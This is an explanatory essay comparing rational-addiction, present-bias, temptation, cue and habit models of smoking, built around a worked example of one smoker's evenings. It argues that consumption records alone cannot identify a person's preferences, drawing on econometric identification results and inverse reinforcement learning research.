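The present bias and temptation models both imply that Dana would be better off in a house without cigarettes, but they differ on whether a relative helps her by talking her out of smoking while the pack stays on the table. The relative leaves her 1.8 better off under present bias but 2.2 worse off under temptation, where she really suffers from the craving and a cigarette would have ended it. If she had a pack on all 100 evenings, the ten on which she didn't smoke were her best under present bias and her worst under temptation.

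In the temptation model, Dana's preferences can stay the same all day. She can prefer a house without cigarettes to one with them, and also prefer smoking to struggling when a pack is in reach. But we can't tell from her record how strong the temptation is. A u of +1 and a t of 1.2 fit the 90 evenings equally well, and with those values she would rather have the cigarettes.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume for simplicity that only the most tempting option on a menu matters, so a second pack of cigarettes in the drawer doesn't make resisting any harder. They acknowledge that temptations might add up. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, change another part of the model by making each further bit of resistance harder than the last.

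In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) apply a model of temptation to drugs. They call consumption compulsive when it differs from what the person would have chosen if she could have committed in advance. A drug is addictive if using more of it makes later use more compulsive. In the model, past use gives temptation more weight but doesn't change the person's view of what would be best.

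In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a tax can never make a drug user better off if she can still afford the most tempting amount, even when the government returns the revenue. She buys less after the tax, but because the tempting amount is still available, she has to resist more. She could have bought the smaller amount before the tax, with the same struggle, and she chose not to. Limiting how much she can get does help her if the drug is addictive and she would ideally use none, because the limit removes the temptation. They therefore warn that a fall in drug use doesn't prove that a policy is working.

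Gul and Pesendorfer's result on taxes depends on assuming that a higher price leaves the temptation as strong as before. They accept that some taxes could help in a more general version of their model. A tax on Dana's cigarettes could therefore help her if a higher price makes them less tempting. *Temptation and Taxation* (Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith, 2010) uses the same kind of preferences to study saving, and finds that a subsidy for savers improves welfare because it makes giving in to impatience less attractive.

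They cite opinion polls to support their version. In a 2002 Connecticut poll, 66% of smokers opposed a 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax and 32% supported it, whereas Gruber and Köszegi's model predicts that smokers would vote for a higher tax. In a later paper, Gruber and Köszegi describe the tax as a form of self-control that smokers value. But a naive smoker who expects to quit next month has little use for such help. The poll is therefore better evidence against sophisticated present bias than against present bias in general.

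### The authority of the long-run view

The −1.8 figure for a present-biased Dana depends on counting the harm as 10, as she does when she plans ahead, rather than 6, as she does in the evening. Gruber and Köszegi defend that choice by imagining a smoker who votes today on a tax that starts tomorrow. The tax affects only her future, so β shrinks all its effects equally and she votes by her long-run preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin go further and treat the preference for immediate gratification as an error.

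Another argument uses Dana's preferences in the evening. Suppose that as she reaches for the pack, she can commit to not smoking tonight or on any later evening. Leaving withdrawal aside, she would give up 2.2 tonight. But she values each later cigarette at −1.1, because both its pleasure and its harm are still ahead of her, so the commitment is worth making if it covers at least three later evenings. Even in the evening, then, she would rather never smoke than always smoke, and she disagrees with her morning self only about tonight's cigarette.

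On that one cigarette, though, taking the long-run view does mean overruling her. Its defenders can say that it counts all 8.2 of her pleasure and rejects only her 40% discount on the harm. But a nurse coming off a night shift who knows exactly what a cigarette will do to her, and wants it anyway, has not miscalculated. And she was not feeling the craving when she made her plan that morning. Cowen, in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, describes an influential version of the theory that splits a person into a long-run, rational self and a short-run, impulsive one. Using those labels already assumes that the morning's plan should take priority over the later craving.

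Gul and Pesendorfer object to dividing a person into separate selves. They describe a smoker who decides to quit, throws out his last pack and visits a friend. The friend offers him a cigarette, and he accepts. When the friend's spouse complains, the friend answers that the self who wanted to quit is not the self who came to visit. Gul and Pesendorfer find this a poor defense because, in their view, there is only one smoker, and the offer harmed him even though he accepted it.

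The example is persuasive, but their smoker had thrown out his cigarettes, while Dana has only said she wants to stop and tried twice. Gul and Pesendorfer judge welfare by what people choose, including when they choose to remove options from themselves, and refuse to second-guess those choices. They concede that this standard makes no sense for naive people, who may turn down a commitment because they wrongly expect to behave well. If smokers misjudge themselves as badly as Chaloupka and colleagues found, this exception is large.

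Chaloupka and colleagues used smokers' own long-run preferences to estimate the loss from continued smoking at about $400 a week, or $80 a pack. As they say, this avoids imposing outside judgments about the costs and benefits, but they still had to choose which of the smokers' preferences to use.

Gruber and Köszegi's tax estimate depends on a similar decision. They calculate that a pack costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life, assuming that smokers die 6.1 years early on average and that a year at the end of life is worth $99,110. With a monthly β of 0.9, the smoker neglects a tenth of that, about $3. The best tax is somewhat lower, because a sophisticated smoker already cuts down to restrain her future self. Their estimates of it range from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on how fast the stock fades and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. Smoking settled quickly after past tax rises,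 which doesn't fit the lowest estimates, so they set a lower bound of about a dollar a pack.

That dollar is added to any tax for the harm smokers do to others. If β is 1, the smoker neglects nothing and the extra tax is zero. The extra tax would be higher for naive smokers, because they also misjudge how much they will smoke.

Gruber and Köszegi also consider judging the tax by the preferences a smoker has on the day it begins, including her present bias. The best tax is then lower than under her long-run preferences, but not by much if δ is close to 1 and β is far from 0, because she still wants to restrain her future smoking. Someone who accepts that smokers have present bias could reject the extra tax altogether only by holding that each cigarette should be judged solely by Dana's preferences on the evening she smokes it.

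Economists also disagree about whether a tax could satisfy all of a smoker's selves. Gruber and Köszegi show that a small tax leaves every self better off in their model, which assumes a very long life. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla, in *Time Inconsistency and Welfare*, argue that taxes alone make the present smoker better off but her later selves worse off, because those selves want less help with self-control. They propose that people buy a license when they start smoking, which would commit their future selves to cigarette taxes with compensation.

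## Models in which cues or habits drive the behavior

In every model so far, Dana smokes because a cigarette looks better to her in the evening than going without, even if she neglects part of the harm or gives in to temptation. In cue and habit theories, a smoker can instead light up without comparing her options, or after comparing them but greatly overestimating what the cigarette is worth. An observer could then learn little about her values from what she does in the evening.

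### Cues that bypass the comparison

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, started from the theory of rational addiction and added one kind of mistake. In their model, an addict is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode, she weighs every option and consequence before deciding whether to use a drug. In the hot mode, she always uses it, whatever she prefers. A cue linked to past use, such as a smell or a party where other people are smoking, can put her in the hot mode.

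Each period in the model has three stages. First, the addict, who is always in the cold mode at this point, decides how to spend the period. She can do something enjoyable that exposes her to cues, do something duller that avoids many of them, or enter a clinic where she cannot get the drug. Chance then determines whether a cue triggers the hot mode. Finally, she uses the drug or abstains. Using moves her one step up a scale of addiction, and abstaining moves her one step down. The higher she is on the scale, the more likely she is to enter the hot mode.

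Bernheim and Rangel assume that the cue does not change the addict's tastes. She gets the same payoff from the drug in either mode, which is why they can call unwanted use a mistake by her own standards. They admit that real cues may also change tastes, but leave this out to study the mistakes alone. In the published version, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), they add that addicts understand and manage their vulnerability to these mistakes.

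Part of their evidence is that a recovering addict with a strong craving is less likely to use if someone reminds him of consequences he already knows about. A reminder adds no information, so it should not affect a person who was already weighing all the consequences. They also offer their own explanation for Becker and Murphy's example of the Vietnam veterans. Those who came home addicted relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the period, perhaps because they met few of their old cues at home. The stress of the war had also ended, and the veterans' low relapse rate is consistent with either explanation.

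The model also changes how an observer should interpret the choices an addict makes before any cue appears. Suppose an evening in a pub is worth 1 unit more to someone than an evening at home, but raises her chance of entering the hot mode from 40% to 80%. If smoking leaves her 2 units worse off, the extra risk lowers her expected value by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units, which is less than the 1 unit she gains, so she goes to the pub. An observer would be wrong to infer that she wants to smoke, because she went for the pub, despite the risk of smoking.

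Deliberate use can also mislead an observer about how much a person values the drug. In the model, some long-term addicts deliberately start using again because further use adds little to the damage and they have little chance of abstaining anyway. Bernheim and Rangel call this resignation. Such a person has good reasons to use but may get very little from the drug.

### How much Dana's evenings reveal

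Suppose a cue puts Dana in the hot mode on 85 of 100 evenings, and she smokes on all 85. She smoked on 90 evenings in total, so she also smoked on 5 of the 15 evenings she spent in the cold mode. The odds of smoking in that mode are 1 to 2, so smoking is worth ln 0.5 = −0.7 to her. If she counts the delayed harm of 10 in full in the cold mode, v is 9.3, and on balance she would rather not smoke.

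The same calculation works for any share of hot evenings, h:

value of smoking − value of not smoking = ln(9 − 10h)

| Share of evenings in the hot mode | Cold evenings on which she smoked | Value of smoking to her | Inferred benefit, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 of 100 | +2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 40 of 50 | +1.4 | 11.4 |
| 80% | 10 of 20 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 85% | 5 of 15 | −0.7 | 9.3 |
| 88% | 2 of 12 | −1.6 | 8.4 |
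| 89% | 1 of 11 | −2.3 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 0 of 10 | no lower limit | no lower limit |

An observer who is unsure whether the share is 75% or 85% cannot tell whether smoking is good or bad for the smoker. Even knowing that each evening had an 85% chance of being hot, the observer would not know how many actually were. The number could easily be 82 or 88, which would put the value of smoking at −0.2 or −1.6.

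When the chance of the hot mode is near 90%, Dana's record is almost useless for estimating v. At 90%, the record is almost equally probable with a v of 0, meaning the cigarette gives her no benefit, and a v of 5. It is only about eight times less probable with a v of 10. When the observer treated every evening as a choice, the record was about ten quadrillion times more probable with a v of 12.2 than with a v of 10.

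The 85% cannot be inferred from the count of evenings. Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, proposes recording how strong the cue was each time. If a person prefers one option without the cue and another with it, an observer who ignores cues will see her choose each on different occasions and may conclude that she is indifferent. Choices made at different cue strengths can reveal both preferences. Experiments on choices in and out of craving also use this approach.

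In Pennesi's model, the cue gives more weight to a second set of preferences instead of switching the comparison off. Pennesi leaves open whether to judge welfare by the cold preferences alone or by both sets combined. Two observers could therefore agree that cues affect Dana on 85 evenings in 100 but disagree about what those evenings show. One might think the cue makes her smoke regardless of her tastes, so those evenings are no evidence of what she values, while the other might think it makes her enjoy the cigarette more, so she may have been right to smoke.

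### Wanting without liking

Another theory holds that different brain processes produce the pull of a drug and the pleasure it gives. Robinson and Berridge, who first published the theory in 1993, review the evidence for it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They call the pleasure liking and the pull "wanting". Cues can trigger "wanting", sometimes without any conscious desire. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues. The pull can then grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades, and it can last for months or years after the person stops using the drug.

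The theory began with an experiment whose result surprised the researchers. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do. The researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of the rats' brains involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and drinking on their own, but still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without showing more pleasure in it. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes.

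Robinson and Berridge also describe a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, and many insisted they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

This study is direct evidence that people can choose a drug without noticing any pleasure or even any preference. But very little was at stake in choosing between two buttons that both felt worthless, so the study does not show that people will put up with serious harm for a drug that gives them no pleasure.

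If "wanting" drives Dana's evening choice, the 12.2 that an observer infers when the cost counts in full measures how strongly she is drawn to the cigarette. The cigarette might be worth only 7 to her, so that each one leaves her 3 worse off, and she would still smoke on 90 evenings. To infer what she values, the observer has to assume that liking is the right measure. But a parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby wants to do it without liking it, and is not making a mistake.

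### A learned value that keeps rising

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), showed how a drug could inflate the value that a person acts on. His model uses temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects it after every experience. Leaving out discounting, the rule is:

error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

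new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

When a reward arrives as expected, the error is zero and the estimate stops changing. Many neuroscientists think short bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. Since addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, Redish added an amount, D, that the learner cannot cancel by expecting the drug. The error after a dose never falls below D, so every dose raises the estimate.

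Suppose that a glass of juice and a dose of a drug each give a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and D is 0.1. The learned value of the juice rises to 1 and stays there. The learned value of the drug passes 1 and then rises by 0.01 with each dose, reaching about 2 after 100 more doses and about 11 after 1,000. An observer who then inferred the learned value perfectly from the person's choices, and took it to be the reward, would overstate the drug's reward elevenfold.

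Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to the drug. In a second version, each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%. The values then stayed finite, and the simulated behavior was similar.

Later evidence counts against the model. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that experimenters later add to the light, because the food is no surprise. Redish predicted that this effect, known as blocking, would not occur with cocaine, because the drug always produces an error signal. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which blocking occurs with addictive drugs.

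They also tested the model's central prediction, that dopamine cells come to respond more strongly to drug cues than to other cues. They trained rats to expect sugar water after one sound and an opioid after another, and recorded from individual dopamine cells. The cells responded about equally to the two sounds, although the rats would work harder for the opioid. They also responded more strongly to the sugar cue, and even to a sound that predicted nothing, than did cells in rats that had never had the drug. Drug use may therefore exaggerate the pull of cues in general, at least for opioids in male rats. These results count against Redish's mechanism but are compatible with Robinson and Berridge's broader claim.

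Compulsive gambling is also hard to explain with this model. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model implies drugs are uniquely addictive, but a slot machine puts no chemical into the brain.

### Habits with no value term

Robinson and Berridge retell a story about the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had just eaten an apple, and he was so used to lighting up after food that he had done it without noticing.

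Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe a model of habits that resembles Guthrie's. One system learns which actions bring reward. A second, the habit system, strengthens whatever the person usually does in a situation, regardless of the result. The two together determine what the person does. The habit system also learns from actions that the first system chose, so a person can begin doing something for a good reason and continue after the reason no longer applies.

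In their simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, until the reward rates swapped after 1,000 rounds. The reward system soon favored B. The habit system still favored A long after the swap and changed only once the simulated person had been choosing B consistently.

Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, looked for such an effect in 70 people. The participants moved a character around a grid, four moves at a time, to collect a target number of points. The researchers pointed out one default route, which was among the best options in about 44% of rounds, but people took it in 54%. The model that best explained their choices combined reward with a count of how often they had taken each route before, and the strength of this repetition effect varied widely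 between people. The change in how often people took the default route is weaker evidence, because it rose only from 53% in the first half to 55% in the second, which could be chance. Legler and colleagues also say they were not testing how habits form.

Their idea of multiplying a value term by a count of past actions is easy to adapt to Dana. With softmax choice for the value term, it becomes:

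log odds of smoking = (v − 10) + ln(past evenings with a cigarette / past evenings without)

If Dana had already smoked on nine evenings in ten for years before the record began, the habit term is ln 9 = 2.2. That accounts for all of her log odds, so v is 10 and she has no preference. If she had smoked on 20 evenings for every one without, the habit term is 3.0 and v is 9.2. These values hold only if habit has its full weight in her case. With a smaller weight, v is closer to 12.2.

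Some animal evidence counts against modeling habits as independent of value. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two sequences of actions for different rewards. When researchers made one reward less attractive, the rats performed the sequence that led to it less often, although the individual movements seemed unaffected. Similarly, a smoker may light a cigarette automatically as one step in an evening routine that she would change if it stopped being worthwhile.

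### Compulsions that bring no pleasure

Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash her hands forty times a day, until the skin cracks, and get no pleasure from it. An observer who assumed softmax choice would conclude that she values washing very highly.

One explanation is that washing relieves anxiety. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, use relief to explain avoidance in OCD and contrast it with the pleasure of drinking. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that the contrast is too simple, because pleasant effects can reinforce compulsive hoarding. If she washes for relief, washing has value to her compared with being anxious and not washing. A relative who turned off the tap would make her evening worse, even if she badly wants to be free of the anxiety.

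If the washing is a habit, she may gain nothing from it. Gillan and colleagues gave this idea some support by linking compulsive symptoms to weaker goal-directed control, meaning less use of knowledge about what an action will lead to. Researchers often measure such control with a two-stage task. The participant picks one of two symbols, each of which usually leads to its own second pair of symbols but leads to the other's pair 30% of the time. The participant then picks from that second pair and can win money. Suppose the participant wins after the first choice leads to the other symbol's pair. Someone who plans ahead will switch to the other symbol next time, because it is more likely to lead to that pair, while someone who just repeats a choice that won will stay with the same symbol.

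However, a person who repeats rewarded actions is still following rewards. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* makes this objection to treating the task as a measure of habit, and Miller and colleagues agree. A poor score suggests that someone plans less, but it does not show that her washing has no value to her.

### Evidence that drug choice follows value

*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) argues that people with addictions mostly take drugs for a purpose, often to relieve distress. The main evidence comes from devaluation tests. A participant learns that one response earns, say, tobacco and another earns chocolate. The researcher then makes one reward less attractive and records which response the participant chooses before experiencing that reward again. Someone acting for the reward will switch at once, while someone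 acting from habit will continue as before.

Young smokers chose tobacco less after smoking as much as they wanted, after reading health warnings, and after a dose of nasal nicotine. Across 11 such tests with drug users, Hogarth counts eight against habit theory and three in its favor. In those three, the users who seemed habitual had also learned the rules of the task less well, so they may have been paying less attention.

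In one study, mood strongly affected how often smokers chose tobacco. The smokers had just smoked their fill, and the experimenters then put them in either a good or a bad mood. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as expected after smoking. Those whose mood got worse chose it more, even though they had just smoked. If Dana is like them, a cigarette is worth more to her on a bad evening, and v is an average over good and bad evenings.

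Habits have also been hard to create in the laboratory. Long training makes rats keep responding after the reward has lost its value, but de Wit and colleagues failed to produce the same change in people. Hogarth notes that even in rats, habits appear mainly when the animal has only one lever to press, and they disappear once it experiences the devalued reward again. Hogarth thinks human drug users are rarely in these conditions, because they have many other things to do and usually get the drug they seek. But Dana's evening, spent in the same chair with a pack within reach, may resemble the single-lever experiments more than Hogarth's argument suggests.

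*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* takes the opposite view, citing direct tests in which people's habits did not depend on their goals. The disagreement may be partly about how much value the reward must lose before behavior changes. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people to act to get it. Making the reward worthless weakened the cue's effect, but making it somewhat less attractive, for example by letting people eat their fill, did not.

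Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, see no general loss of goal-directed control in addiction, but think drug use itself can become a habit in particular circumstances, such as stress. Only three of Hogarth's 11 tests offered participants their own drug, so the other eight cannot rule this out. Those three tests, all with young smokers, found no signs of habit, but they took place in an experimental setting rather than where the participants usually smoked.

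Hogarth's evidence makes it harder to dismiss Dana's evening smoking as automatic, but it does not show that smoking is good for her. A smoker can light up for relief and still overestimate the relief or underweight the harm. Hogarth says that bad moods can make a drug seem valuable enough to outweigh the goal of abstaining, which is close to an explanation based on present bias.

Users' response to price is another check. Bernheim and Rangel accept that higher prices reduce drug use, but their addict considers the price only in the cold mode, which limits the immediate effect. Suppose a tax makes each cigarette cost Dana 1 unit more. If she compares her options every evening, her log odds of smoking fall from 2.2 to 1.2, and she smokes on about 77 evenings in 100. If a cue puts her in the hot mode on 85% of evenings, the tax can change her choice only on the other 15%, and she smokes on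 about 87 evenings in 100. Over a longer period she could cut down further, because she could avoid cues and each evening without a cigarette would make the hot mode less likely.

Simulated users in Redish's model also respond to price, but they cut back about half as steeply for a drug as for natural rewards, and the model predicts that they respond less as they gain experience. A habit of the kind in Dana's formula does not reduce the first response. The tax would still lower her log odds of smoking by 1, and she would smoke on 77 evenings at first, then on fewer as the habit weakened. A sharp drop after a tax would therefore be evidence against a hot mode on 85% of evenings, but not against habit.

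## Why a record of consumption cannot select the model

The observer now has three answers about Dana, all from the same 90 evenings.

| Model | How it predicts 90 evenings in 100 | Inferred benefit, v | Value of an evening's smoking to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Log odds of 12.2 − 10 = 2.2 | 12.2 | +2.2 |
| Present bias, β = 0.6, long-run standard | Log odds of 8.2 − 6 = 2.2 | 8.2 | −1.8 |
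| Cues, hot mode on 85% of evenings | 85 hot evenings, plus a third of the other 15 | 9.3 | −0.7 |

All three models give Dana a 90% chance of smoking on any given evening. If each evening is an independent draw, they also give the same probability to any record of evenings. The likelihoods then cancel in Bayes' rule, so the record doesn't change the observer's odds on each model.

A longer record does not help. With 100 evenings, the observer can estimate the log odds of smoking to within about 0.7 either way. With 10,000 evenings, the margin falls to about 0.07 if Dana smokes on the same share of them. The observer would become surer that smoking is worth 2.2 to her if rational addiction is true, and surer that it is worth −1.8 if she has a β of 0.6, but the two answers would still differ by 4. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of this kind of data could distinguish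 the explanations.

The order of the evenings might add a little information. If the ten evenings without a cigarette came in two runs of five, they were probably her two attempts to quit. But that pattern could come from a rational addict trying out a method, a present-biased smoker whose resolve lasted five days, or a smoker who spent five days away from her usual cues.

### Splitting behavior into a reward and a planner

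Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward, which is how much each outcome is worth to her, and a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behavior, including her biases and slips. The observation model is meant to describe the planner. They then suppose that the observer has the best possible record of behavior, one that shows what the person would do in every situation.

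Even this observer cannot rule out any reward, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior.

Suppose a man orders tea instead of coffee every morning. He could be a perfect maximizer who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, or a perfect minimizer, who always picks the option he values least, and who values tea at −1 and coffee at 0. In either case he would order tea every morning for life, but a friend who brings him tea gives him the drink he values more only if he is a maximizer.

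The friend cannot hedge well either. Always bringing tea loses 1 if the man is a minimizer, and always bringing coffee loses 1 if he is a maximizer. Tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average in both cases. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that a helper who knows nothing about the reward cannot guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss, or 0.5 in this case.

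The observer cannot rule out the minimizer just by preferring simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. By that measure, the minimizer is about as simple as the maximizer, because the two programs differ only by two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward. The same change turns any sensible account of a person into an opposite account of about the same length.

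The very simplest accounts are absurd. Any program that reproduces a person's behavior must contain that behavior in some form, so it cannot be much shorter than a bare description of what she does. Three accounts add almost nothing to the description:

- She values nothing and just behaves this way.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and she maximizes.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and she minimizes.

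A sensible account is longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would need a figure for each. Mindermann and Armstrong argue only informally that the sensible account is longer, and they label the claim a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account is a single character long.

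The first absurd account is close to a pure habit theory of Dana, in which she values neither option and smokes on nine evenings in ten out of habit. Rational addiction is the simplest of the three models in the table because it needs neither β nor a hot mode. An observer who always chose the simplest of the three would arrive at +2.2, but a model's simplicity is poor evidence about whether Dana counts the harm in full.

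Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong explain this by "normative assumptions", which are shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot have derived these beliefs from observation alone. The beliefs are enough to rule out the idea that a man who orders tea daily hates it, but not to choose between the three models of Dana, because each model has supporters among sensible people who have studied smokers for years.

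### What an observer can recover when discounting is not exponential

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that infers rewards from behavior, and most of its methods assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, asked what an observer can learn about someone who discounts differently.

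In their example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and exercising brings a benefit of 30 a step later. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a cost or benefit t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise looks worthwhile, at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Someone who sticks to the original plan joins and exercises, a naive person joins and goes home, and a sophisticated person never joins.

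Suppose an observer knows exactly how a person discounts, knows whether she is naive or sophisticated, and sees an unlimited number of her softmax choices. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can then work out how much better one action seems to her than another in every situation, after she discounts everything that follows, but not how much of that difference comes now and how much comes later. This split does not change the best course of action for someone who discounts exponentially. It does matter for other people, and in nearly every environment their choices do not determine what would be best under exponential discounting.

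So far the observer has known that the delayed harm is 10. Suppose instead that the observer knows Dana's β is 0.6 but does not know the harm. A harm of 10 with a v of 8.2 predicts 90 evenings, and so does a harm of 5 with a v of 5.2, because 8.2 − 6 and 5.2 − 3 both equal 2.2. Smoking leaves her 1.8 worse off in the first case and 0.2 better off in the second. If β were 1, the observer could work out her gain without knowing the harm. A harm of 10 would go with a v of 12.2 and a harm of 5 with a v of 7.2, and she would gain 2.2 either way.

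Medical research can estimate a real smoker's illness and lost years, but not how much she minds them. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether exponential discounting is the right standard for her.

### Changes that affect only the future

To find out how much weight Dana gives the future, an observer can look for something that changes the future but not tonight, such as an announced tax rise. Gruber and Köszegi collected the dates on which American states passed cigarette tax rises and the dates on which the taxes took effect. Sales rose in between because people stocked up (in California, from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December), so Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at how much new mothers reported smoking during pregnancy. These women smoked about 1.8% less for each 10% that the coming tax would add to the price. This is evidence that they looked ahead, but it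 doesn't show that their preferences were consistent over time, because present-biased smokers also give the future some weight.

The size of a response can be more useful, because a single change of the right kind can separate models that 10,000 ordinary evenings could not. Suppose Dana learns that the delayed harm is 12 rather than 10, and that she enjoys tonight's cigarette as much as before. If she is a rational addict, the extra 2 counts in full, and she will smoke on about 55 evenings in 100. If her β is 0.6, only 1.2 of it counts, and she will smoke on about 73. If a cue puts her in the hot mode on 85 evenings, the news can affect only the other 15, and she will smoke on about 86.

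It separates them only if the observer considers all three. An observer who considered only discounting would see 86 evenings, calculate that the log odds had fallen by about 0.4 when the harm rose by 2, and conclude that β was about 0.2. The observer would then estimate v at about 4.1 and the loss from each cigarette at 5.9, whereas the loss in the cue model is 0.7.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, determine the limits of this method. They first prove that without such changes, for any β and any ordinary discount factor δ, exactly one set of utilities fits the observed choices. Dana's formula, v = 2.2 + 10β, is a simple example of this result.

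An exclusion restriction is the assumption that a variable affects the future but leaves some present payoff unchanged. In the simplest case, one restriction identifies the product βδ, the weight a person gives the next period compared with now. Separating β from δ takes a second restriction and at least three periods, because a comparison between two future periods depends on δ but not on β. Even then, more than one pair of values may fit. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that a single restriction may leave several possible discount factors even for people with no present bias.

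β and δ are harder to separate in real samples. Someone with a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.6 is mainly impatient, while someone with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.9 is mainly present-biased, but the product is 0.54 for both. Abbring and colleagues find that β and δ affect predicted choices so similarly that researchers can estimate the product precisely but not either factor. They suggest looking for choices that reverse as the time to act approaches, or for people who restrict their own later options.

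These results also assume that people are sophisticated. An earlier proof by Fang and Wang covered partly naive people, but Abbring and Daljord showed that it was incorrect. Tsubota's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) recovers β, δ and the utilities from how choices change over time, but it too assumes sophisticated people, and its model has a fixed last period, which Dana's evenings do not. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, a study of the use of insecticide-treated mosquito nets in rural India, classifies a little over two-thirds of its sample as time-inconsistent. Its method gives exact preferences for consistent and sophisticated people but only a range for naive ones. This makes it less useful for studying smokers, who tend to overestimate their chance of abstaining.

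Researchers have also tried to infer β using cigarette prices. Gruber and Köszegi hoped to compare smokers' responses to nearer and more distant future price rises, but their estimate of the overall response was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to split up. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, used a survey that followed Russian smokers from 2006 to 2018. In their model, this year's smoking depends on last year's and next year's. After adjusting for ordinary discounting, the two influences are equal if smokers are time-consistent, but next year's is weaker if they are naively present-biased. They found almost no difference (p = 0.991) and could not reject consistency.

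This supports rational addiction only weakly. To remove ordinary discounting, Piccoli and Tiezzi rely on the ratio of two price effects, each only about twice its standard error, so the test could miss a considerable bias. The test is also not designed to detect sophisticated present bias. The sample includes people only in years when they smoked, which leaves out those who had managed to quit.

### When the observer assumes the wrong model

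With so little evidence, an observer may default to the standard assumption that people are rational apart from random noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this assumption on simulated people whose true preferences they knew. They point out that researchers could check inferences about real people's preferences only if they had already solved the inference problem.

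Researchers found that an observer who knew people's bias often learned more about their preferences than about those of rational people, though they had expected biased people's preferences to be harder to infer. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to guess which of four sets of preferences she had. A driver who planned far ahead merged in the same way whatever her preferences, so her driving revealed almost nothing about them. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged if she did not, so her driving revealed about half of what there was to learn.

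Random error can be informative for the same reason. A perfect maximizer who prefers smoking by 0.1 and one who prefers it by 10 both smoke every evening. With softmax noise, the first smokes on about 52 evenings in 100 and the second on practically all of them. The figure of 2.2 for Dana exists only because she did not smoke on ten evenings.

An observer with the wrong model can do worse than one who ignores behavior and keeps the prior. This sometimes happened when Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as noisily rational. In one case, a person took a nearby reward because she did not look far enough ahead to consider a more distant one. An observer who assumed she had compared the two concluded that the nearby one could not be much worse. Likewise, suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether smoking is good for Dana, and her β is really 0.6. If the observer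 applies the rational addiction model to her 90 evenings, they will become nearly certain of the wrong answer.

In many of the simulations, knowing the kind of bias was enough, even without knowing its exact strength. Dana is too close to the line between loss and gain for the observer to rely on that. If her β is 0.6 and the observer guesses 0.8, the observer will mistake her loss for a small gain.

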